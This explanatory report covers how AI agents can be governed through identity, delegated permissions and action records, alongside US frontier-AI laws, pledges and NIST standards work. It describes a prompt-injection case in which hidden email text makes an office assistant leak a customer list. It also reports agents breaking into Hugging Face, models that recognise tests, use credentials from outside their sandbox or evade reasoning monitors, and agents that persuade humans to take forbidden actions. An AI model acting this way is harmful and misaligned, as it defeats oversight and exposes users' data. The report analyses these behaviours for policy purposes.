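# Governing AI agents by identity, delegated authority and records of action

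## What it means to govern an agent's actions instead of its model

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, through tools or online services, with limited human supervision. The model is the trained component that takes in text or other data and produces an output. In most current agents, it is a language model. A model alone cannot send an email or buy anything. It becomes part of an agent when a developer connects it to tools and adds instructions, memory and a routine that calls it repeatedly until the task ends. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) does not count foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run, as agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for a planned project at the US standards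 agency NIST, similarly leaves out systems that consist only of a language model and its training data.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when it can achieve harder goals, work in more complex surroundings, adapt better to surprises, and get further without human help.

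Model evaluation means testing a model's abilities or behaviour, usually before release, to judge its risk. For instance, testers might check whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Most rules for advanced AI rely on such tests. A second line of work starts from the action and examines which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, and what proof remains.

### Four questions

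Someone who has to decide whether to trust an agent, or to find out afterwards what went wrong, may want to know any of the following:

- What can the model do?
- Which agent is this?
- What may this agent do?
- What did it do?

Model evaluation measures capability. Questions about an agent's identity, permissions and past actions belong to an older field, computer access control. Companies have had logins, access rules and logs for decades. But Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that companies built these controls for human staff, whom somebody enrols, and for long-running programs, whose possible actions a reviewer can list by reading the code. An agent, by contrast, may exist for a single task, and its model chooses its actions while it runs. Anyone who can call a model over the internet can create an agent, so a company may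 not know how many it has.

Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds controls of this sort, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But their central argument does not depend on the product. They argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, because a model's alignment is separate from the access a company gives it. They would add two checks to the list above: whether the company knows the agent exists, and whether any of its components has changed since somebody last looked.

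### One email, step by step

Suppose Dana, who works at a small firm, tells her office assistant, an AI agent, to email the March sales report to the firm's outside accountant. Dana is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that developed the assistant is the provider, and Dana's firm, which put it to use, is the deployer. The file store and the mail system are services, which the agent sends requests to.

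Before the file store releases the report, it has to authenticate the agent, which means checking that the agent is the one it claims to be. Typically the agent presents an access token, a signed and usually short-lived digital permit, and the file store verifies the signature.

Authorization is the decision about what an authenticated agent may do. Dana's email needs at least two such decisions, one for opening the file and one for sending it outside the firm, because access to a document need not include authority to transmit it (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). The firm cares about whom the assistant writes to and what it attaches, and a network rule that lets the assistant reach the mail system doesn't control either. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish a permission, which covers a specific operation, from an approval, which is an explicit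 yes from the user or a reviewer. The firm might let the assistant write to colleagues freely but require Dana's approval before it sends anything to an outsider.

The assistant can send mail for Dana by impersonation or by delegation. Under impersonation, it acts with her credentials, either because she gave it her password or because it runs inside an account where she has already logged in, and its actions look like hers. Under delegation, Dana gives the assistant limited authority, and the mail system can identify both of them. This distinction is older than today's agents. *RFC 8693*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program requests security tokens of either type.

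Impersonation takes less work to set up, and it is widespread. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, people now commonly give agents both personal and work credentials. But if Dana's account sends something strange, nobody reading the mail log can tell whether she or the assistant sent it.

The firm would then want an action record, which is a record of who acted, for whom, under what permission and with what result. Here it might show that assistant 7, acting for Dana under a permission to send sales reports to the accountant, sent the March file at 14:05 and that the mail system accepted it. If the assistant had first called another agent, known as a sub-agent, to shorten the report, there would be a second record. Linked records form an audit trail, from which an investigator can reconstruct the whole sequence. With good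 enough signatures, they also provide non-repudiation, meaning that Dana cannot credibly deny an approval she gave.

### Why testing the model does not settle the rest

The same model could power Dana's assistant, an agent that can only read a shared calendar, and a fraudster's agent connected to a telephone line. The model's test results would be identical in all three cases, but the agents would have different users, tools and permissions, and would leave different traces. As Chan and colleagues point out in the visibility paper, testing before release does not account for the tools that users and deployers connect afterwards, further training, or the way they structure calls to the model.

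The remaining questions require facts about one running agent, but a test gives facts about a type. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, call the particular agent an "instance", roughly one user's session with a system, and compare it to an individual Boeing 747 with its own tail number. Providers' published documentation describes the type. A user account separates Dana's activity from a colleague's but does not distinguish between two of her agents. An access token for one service generally does not help another service recognise the same agent.

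A more realistic test could narrow the gap. Shavit and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole agent, with its tools, in conditions as close as possible to those of real use. They explain that this remains hard because small error rates compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100 and failures are independent, an agent completes a fifty-step task without error only about 60 percent of the time. The usual measure of success, whether the agent finished the job, also doesn't show whether it stayed within its permissions. An assistant that converted Dana's report on an outside website before mailing it would pass, even though it had disclosed the figures to a company that nobody had approved.

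Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on what came before it. An agent may be allowed to read a salary file and to write to an outsider, but doing the first and then the second is a leak. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) formally defines a policy as a function that returns the probability that an action breaks a rule. The function's four inputs are the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes next, and the state of the organisation. A provider testing a model before release has none of these inputs for the model's future deployments.

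### What identity and records leave open

Suppose Dana's firm has given its assistant its own identity and a narrow delegated permission, and keeps a complete record of its actions. The assistant then opens a message that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to attach last month's customer list to its next email to the accountant, whose mailbox an attacker controls. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. If the assistant complies and its permission covers such attachments, the attacker gets the customer list even though the token is genuine, the recipient is approved and the record is accurate.

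A tighter permission would have limited the loss, but the firm could estimate how likely this model is to obey hidden text only by testing it. Shavit and colleagues raise a subtler case, in which an agent that may not take some action sends a permitted email persuading a human to take it. NIST's specialists warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain access that nobody gave it by exploiting a software flaw or finding forgotten credentials. Such tendencies are also properties of the model.

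Identity checks also work only where someone requires the agent to identify itself. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, who see only an invented persona and have no direct way to trace the operator. Some harms don't involve a service that could check identity. A model that explains to its user how to make a weapon doesn't have to present a token or request permission, and a log of the exchange helps only after the fact. For such harms, controls on action offer no equivalent to testing and restricting the model before release.

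### The research proposals of 2023 to 2025

Researchers worked out most of these ideas before agents were in wide use. Shavit and colleagues began from a problem of blame. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the credit card, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Each can point at the others. The white paper therefore asks that at least one person or company be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and it proposes seven practices:

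- evaluating whether the agent suits the task;
- limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them;
- setting cautious default behaviour;
- making its activity legible to the user, including a ledger of its actions;
- monitoring it automatically;
- making its actions attributable;
- keeping it interruptible.

Shavit and colleagues suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, so that its actions could be attributed. Identification would stay optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but a bank could require it before a transaction.

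The next three proposals share a lead author, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The visibility paper, from January 2024, assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and out of an agent it runs, whereas a service sees only the requests that reach it. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware has no deployer to monitor the agent. For large operations without a deployer, the paper considered monitoring by the companies that rent out computing power. It did not call for immediate adoption, partly because a full log of a personal agent's activity would record much of its owner's life.

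The June 2024 paper on IDs proposed that each ID contain a unique string and a set of attributes, such as past incidents, safety certificates or links to the agents that created this one. An attacker could defeat the system by altering an ID in transit, forging one in another party's name, or attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. In one scenario, a scammer's agent spawns sub-agents, spread over several deployers, to make fraudulent calls. The telephone company logs each caller's ID, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues conceded that police might also find them by tracing internet addresses, only more slowly, and that a scammer could pick a deployer that issues no IDs. They recommended limited experiments, with access still open to agents that carry no ID.

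Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, widened the frame to everything outside the agent that shapes what it can do to others. They group these systems by function:

- attribution, which ties actions to agents and to people or companies;
- interaction, which includes separate channels for agent traffic and ways for a human to step in;
- response, which covers incident reports and the undoing of actions.

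A firm benefits from being able to undo an agent's mistakes even if no other firm can, while an ID is of little use until other parties recognise it. As an example of how certificates fail, the paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), published the same month, added a reason for optimism about records: unlike human representatives, software agents can document their own activity automatically and in detail.

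### Three readings

Testing and access control address different questions, so neither can make the other redundant. Whether governance is moving from testing to access control therefore depends on where legislators, standards bodies, courts and companies put their effort. The laws, standards projects, payment protocols and incidents of the past two years could support any of three interpretations.

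One meaning is replacement, in which governments let model evaluation lapse and rely on controls over what agents do. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) comes closest to this in spirit. It would govern the point where an agent causes an irreversible effect and leave the agent's reasoning and planning alone. An example of such an effect is acting on a prescription before an authoritative source has confirmed a check for drug interactions. A law that excused a provider from testing because its agents carry IDs and keep records would be good evidence for replacement.

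The early research fits much better with adding the new controls to the old ones than with replacing them. Shavit and colleagues list evaluation first among their practices, and the proposed IDs can include a model's test results. Chan, Wei and colleagues compare training the agent to driver education and infrastructure to traffic lights, and say the two are often complementary. If the new controls are an addition, the same authorities should be asking for both kinds.

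The work may instead be splitting between institutions that test models and others that check identities and permissions, with each group paying little attention to what the other does. An example would be a payment network that requires signed proof of a purchase order but never checks which model placed it. This division could be efficient, since a bank has no particular skill in testing models. But it could also leave no institution responsible for examining the combination of a particular model and a particular permission. Shavit and colleagues recognised this difficulty in 2023, when they listed as an open question which evaluations of an agent should fall to the model's developer and which to the deployer.

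## Rules that still centre on testing the model: US frontier laws and voluntary pledges

US rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models, offer little evidence that governance is moving from tests to identity and permissions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies based on the computing power they used to train a model. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, promises auditors for the companies that build frontier models. In November 2026, the Paris Call and a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more testing by outsiders.

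In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The companies that signed a pledge that autumn therefore had a recent reason to worry about what agents do on other people's systems, but they still promised mainly to monitor their models and to let auditors check the monitoring.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains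 one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with their affiliates.

The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

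- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests whether a model has reached them, and what protections it then applies. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

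SB 53 doesn't prescribe a specific test or pass mark, and a company may truthfully report that it involved no outside evaluator. The penalty section, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a false statement about it, or fails to report an incident.

An earlier draft of the bill relied less on the companies' own claims because it required independent audits starting in 2030. In response to opponents, the sponsors dropped that requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

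### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments that the legislature took up in January. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The original act's test of coverage included spending more than $100 million on computing for training, but the final act uses California's test. The final act also omits the third-party audits that an earlier version included.

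The act is not yet in force. Its codified transparency section takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026). Until then, California's is the only binding law of the two.

The definitions of catastrophic risk in the text published by the New York State Senate match California's almost word for word. The two states differ more on reporting. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, whereas New York will allow 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. New York can also penalise repeat violations more heavily. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to an amendment bill on the New York State Senate's website.

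Both laws might be short-lived. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes the tension between separate state standards and the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

### What the state laws require of agents

SB 53 does not require agents to identify themselves, services to check an agent's authority, or anyone to keep a record of an agent's actions. New York's provisions on frameworks, transparency and incidents follow California's and also lack these requirements. The closest SB 53 comes to a record-keeping rule is requiring a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

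Suppose Dana's office assistant runs on a frontier model. SB 53 places duties on the company that trained the model, but none on Dana's firm, which chose the assistant's tools and gave it access to the mail system. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. An agent always combines a model with other software, so after a serious incident the model's developer could argue that the tools or permissions were at fault. Records of what the agent did would be the natural evidence for settling that argument, but the law doesn't require them.

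Legislators wrote these laws for disasters with dozens of victims or a billion dollars in damage. An assistant that leaks a customer list falls far below that threshold, so the laws were unlikely to include rules on whom an assistant may email. The two statutes are good evidence that nothing has replaced model evaluation, but weak evidence about whether other institutions are building controls on agents alongside it.

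### Federal review and the White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also tests agents. The EU, by contrast, legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them.

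In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that built on the voluntary approach. The order directed officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners" (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The White House presented a framework to the leading companies in early August but did not publish it, and smaller laboratories complained about the secrecy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

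The Accord came next. Trump published it on September 29, 2026, under the name "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The last two words are simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The signatories besides Trump were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly in full, commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits":

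- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The third layer does not require outside testing of models. An auditor who assesses whether controls operate as intended could confirm that a company runs its biosecurity test before every release and sends the results to the right people, without judging whether the test would catch a dangerous model. The wording lets a company choose to hire an "evaluator" who looks deeper.

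The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei, who had just signed it, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

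The original document set no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

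Critics have focused on this looseness. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argued that the Accord also needs rules for auditors, partly because careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. The history of the privacy certifier TRUSTe is a reason to take this argument seriously.

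### The Paris Call and Amodei's plan

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the Call is too weak. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it lets each company decide where testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

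In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks and accept outside testing. It would also place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

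Of these measures, the resident evaluators would probably change testing the most, because they would work inside the company and could see how the model behaved during training and what the company's own agents are doing now. A tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks sees only what the company hands over. The waiting period also goes beyond testing, because it restricts how a company uses a model it may never have released.

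Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than a newcomer could. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage with a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53. But whether the tests still give reliable answers may matter more than who would profit from them.

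### Models that suspect a test

A safety test predicts real behaviour only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. This is doubtful when the model can detect that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

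The figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how confident it was or whether it concluded that it was in one. The figure also does not show how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, since a model might note that it could be in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. To estimate how often behaviour changed, researchers would have to compare what the model does in similar situations with and without the suspicion.

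The figure also leaves out how often the model raises the possibility that it is being tested during ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all sessions are tests. If the model raised the possibility in 96 percent of tests and 90 percent of real sessions, about 52 percent of the sessions in which it did so would be tests (96 out of 186). If it raised the possibility in only 5 percent of real sessions, the share would be about 95 percent (96 out of 101). In the first case the model is suspicious in nearly every session, while in the second it can tell tests from real work and could in principle behave well only in tests.

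A low percentage would not be very reassuring either. Evaluators usually detect such suspicions in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so they would miss cases where the model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

Anthropic's own results show why this makes a good score harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder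 to predict. The lower figure could reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

More than one company has this problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

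This strain is a reason to monitor what agents do after release, when the consequences are real and there is more behaviour to observe. It is also a reason to use permissions that hold whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. If Dana's assistant has no token for the payroll system, the firm doesn't need to know whether the assistant behaved well in a test only because it was being tested.

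### Why regulators still need tests before release

Defenders of testing reasonably reply that for some dangers, such as help with making a weapon, a record of what an agent did comes too late to prevent the harm. A developer that has published a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can download and run, also cannot take them back. A regulator who wants to know about such an ability before release needs somebody to test for it.

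The reply is a stronger objection to records than to permissions, because an access rule can stop an action before it does any harm. For example, a laboratory supplier can refuse an order that an agent has no authority to place. But the supplier has to know which orders are dangerous. Whoever sets a permission also has to know what the agent could do with it, including whether its model can find unknown software flaws, and finding that out requires testing the model.

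Evaluation awareness makes some test results less reliable than others. If a model completes a difficult hacking task, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure is less informative, because the model may have held back or the testers may have prompted it badly. In tests of behaviour, the reassuring result likewise deserves more doubt. Stealing credentials in a test is a warning sign, even if the model was arguably only playing along, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Testing is therefore still better at finding danger than at certifying safety. SB 53 and the Accord both call for companies to look for danger, but the companies and the public may be tempted to treat the results as certification of safety.

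### Internal use and incident reports

Even these rules extend beyond testing before release. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its framework must also address the risk that a model gets around oversight. New York's version likewise provides for confidential summaries, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Internal use matters because a company's most capable agents may work inside the company for months before any customer can use them.

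The Accord goes a little further towards governing actions. Its first layer covers deployment as well as training, and the companies promise to keep their models from hacking into systems or entering them "in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). To keep that promise, a company has to watch what its agents do. In October the leaders of the White House's AI task force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

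California's existing duty to report "critical safety incidents" is narrower than the name suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the definition of catastrophic risk includes the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

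The July break-in would be hard to fit into any category but the last, because nobody was hurt and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. When California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, it relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both are much older and more general than SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

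When an incident qualifies, SB 53 requires the developer to give the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to state which agent acted, whose credentials it used, or who gave it permission.

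## The US standards agency's work on agent identity

A company whose agents work under its employees' logins could not say which agent caused an incident, even if a law like SB 53 demanded it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, is working on how companies could identify their agents. NIST cannot fine anyone, and its work on agents leads to voluntary guidance. The agency also tests models, so its programme shows how a single institution combines model testing with guidance on agents.

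CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates models before release, is also tasked with leading evaluations of foreign adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and hidden backdoors, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory works on computer security standards, including those for digital identity. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), where NIST builds demonstration systems with technology companies, is running the project on agent identity.

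A June letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining in CAISI, which handles the testing side, even as concern about national security grew.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. The reasons in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* are largely commercial. If people don't trust agents, or if agents can't work with one another and with existing systems, the market may fragment and adoption may stall. The initiative has three parts, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes:

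- **Standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for the industry groups that draft new ones. It also represents US interests in international standards bodies.
- **Protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that keep agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects and their security.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can authenticate themselves, and develops security evaluations that protocol designers and consumers can use.

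The research part therefore includes identity and testing. In the announcement, the agency promised further guidelines, and listening sessions starting in April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on January 8, CAISI had already asked how to measure and improve the security of agent systems. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* says the request concentrated on risks that come from machine learning, such as prompt injection and the poisoning of training data, and counts more than 80 substantive comments. Comments were due on March 9, and on May 18 NIST published an overview of them by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*.

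In 2025, NIST began a separate project to produce "control overlays" for AI. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as rules for managing accounts and keeping logs. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay selects the controls that suit one type of system and adds instructions for applying them. Federal agencies already have to choose controls from this catalogue, so an overlay for agents could influence them more than other NIST guidance does.

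NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents, but neither has reached a public draft. The project's only published outline, from January 2026, covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications instead of taking actions. The latest update in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), dated October 20, renames the project. An executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

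### What the concept paper asks

The most detailed part of the programme is the February 2026 concept paper in which Booth and colleagues propose the NCCoE project. It consists mostly of questions, starting with general ones about how companies use agents, followed by questions on five subjects.

The paper's questions about **identification** include what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that information should last or change with each task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. A permanent identity makes it easier to connect an agent's actions over several months. An identity that exists for only one task limits what a thief can do with it, but investigators then need another way to connect the agent's tasks.

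On **authentication**, it asks what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity, and how a company should issue, update and revoke the cryptographic keys that provide that proof.

The paper has more questions about **authorization** than about any other topic. One is how to apply "least privilege", the security rule that a program should have only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another concerns combined data. Suppose Dana may see her department's total salary bill each month, and may also see who joined and when. After a month with one new arrival, her assistant could combine the two to work out that person's salary, which Dana may not be allowed to know. A system that checks each request separately would not detect this, because each request was permitted. Other questions are how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action,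 and how it might convey what it intends to do.

The paper's questions about auditing are how to make agents log their actions and intentions so that nobody can secretly alter the logs, and how to trace an action back to a human's authorization. Its questions about prompt injection are how to prevent attacks and how to limit the damage after one succeeds.

The project itself would have five areas of interest:

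- identifying agents, so that access systems can tell them from people;
- authorizing them, with decisions that take the agent's identity into account;
- delegating access, by linking each agent to a specific user;
- logging what agents do, what data they generate and what results;
- tracking the sources of the prompts and data that an agent takes in, so that access decisions can consider them.

None of the five areas is devoted to prompt injection, although data tracking could help against it. If the system has recorded that an instruction came from an outsider's email and not from Dana, it can block the assistant from acting on that instruction. None of the areas involves measuring how often a model follows injected instructions.

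Booth and colleagues would use existing standards where they can, including OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. SCIM, a standard for creating and removing user accounts across many systems, might do the same for agents' identities. The NCCoE would finish by publishing a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories from commercially available technology.

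### Which agents the project leaves out

The concept paper covers agents inside companies and government agencies, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It suggests three uses: office assistants, agents that analyse security information, and agents that write and deploy software. The initial project will not address external agents from untrusted sources. Later versions could include agents that face the public or work for individuals.

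The project is aimed at agents like Dana's assistant. Her firm can register it, give it credentials and require the file store to check them. But suppose a customer's personal agent logs into the firm's website to change an order. The firm did not create that agent and doesn't know what model it uses. If the customer has simply given it a password, the firm may not be able to tell that an agent is using the site. The firm cannot solve this by managing its own agents better.

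The exclusion therefore removes most cases in which the two sides have no existing relationship: shopping agents on retail sites, agents that collect data from websites, and agents that fraudsters run. The project doesn't cover the romance-scam agent or the fraudulent callers in the early research proposals. It also doesn't cover Hugging Face's side of the July 2026 break-in, because the intruders were somebody else's agents. For OpenAI, though, they were agents inside the company, so the project's advice on credentials and permissions could apply to them.

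Starting with companies is practical because a firm can require its own agents to carry an identity without waiting for that ID to be widely recognized, as it would need to be on the open internet. But the project's success inside companies would be only weak evidence that a shop or a bank could identify a stranger's agent.

NIST acknowledged in *Back to the Future*, its August 2026 post on agent identity, that companies have little or no control over an agent's identity in consumer settings. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is in the early stages of exploring agent credentials that would be bound to a user's identity. NIST also wrote that people will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure way to give an agent access is also easy.

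### Five bad practices

The concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on what NIST learned from them. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who also worked on the concept paper, drew on these responses for the August post, which warns against five practices that already caused trouble before companies had AI agents.

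Sharing credentials leads to impersonation. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the person or system that operates the agent.

**Long-lived keys** are a different problem because they work for whoever holds them. Many online services accept an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. The key doesn't prove who sent it, and it often gives access to everything the service offers. Developers leave such keys exposed in configuration files and logs, and an agent that carries one between tools and networks adds more places where it can leak. The post recommends short-lived tokens that work only for a particular service and a narrow purpose. It also notes that some newer tokens work only with a matching secret key, so a thief can't use the token alone.

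**Broad access** is a bigger risk with agents than with staff because agents work faster and may try several routes to a goal. An agent with permission to delete a whole dataset may do so while following a harmless instruction. Modern access systems do not fix this by themselves, since a company can grant overly broad permissions in those too.

**Local user accounts** combine several of these faults. Many developers run agents on their own computers, under their own login. The agent then has all of the user's access, its commands look like the user's, and the company has trouble keeping a central list of its agents. The post acknowledges that people will keep doing this because it is convenient, and suggests confining the agent to a sandbox.

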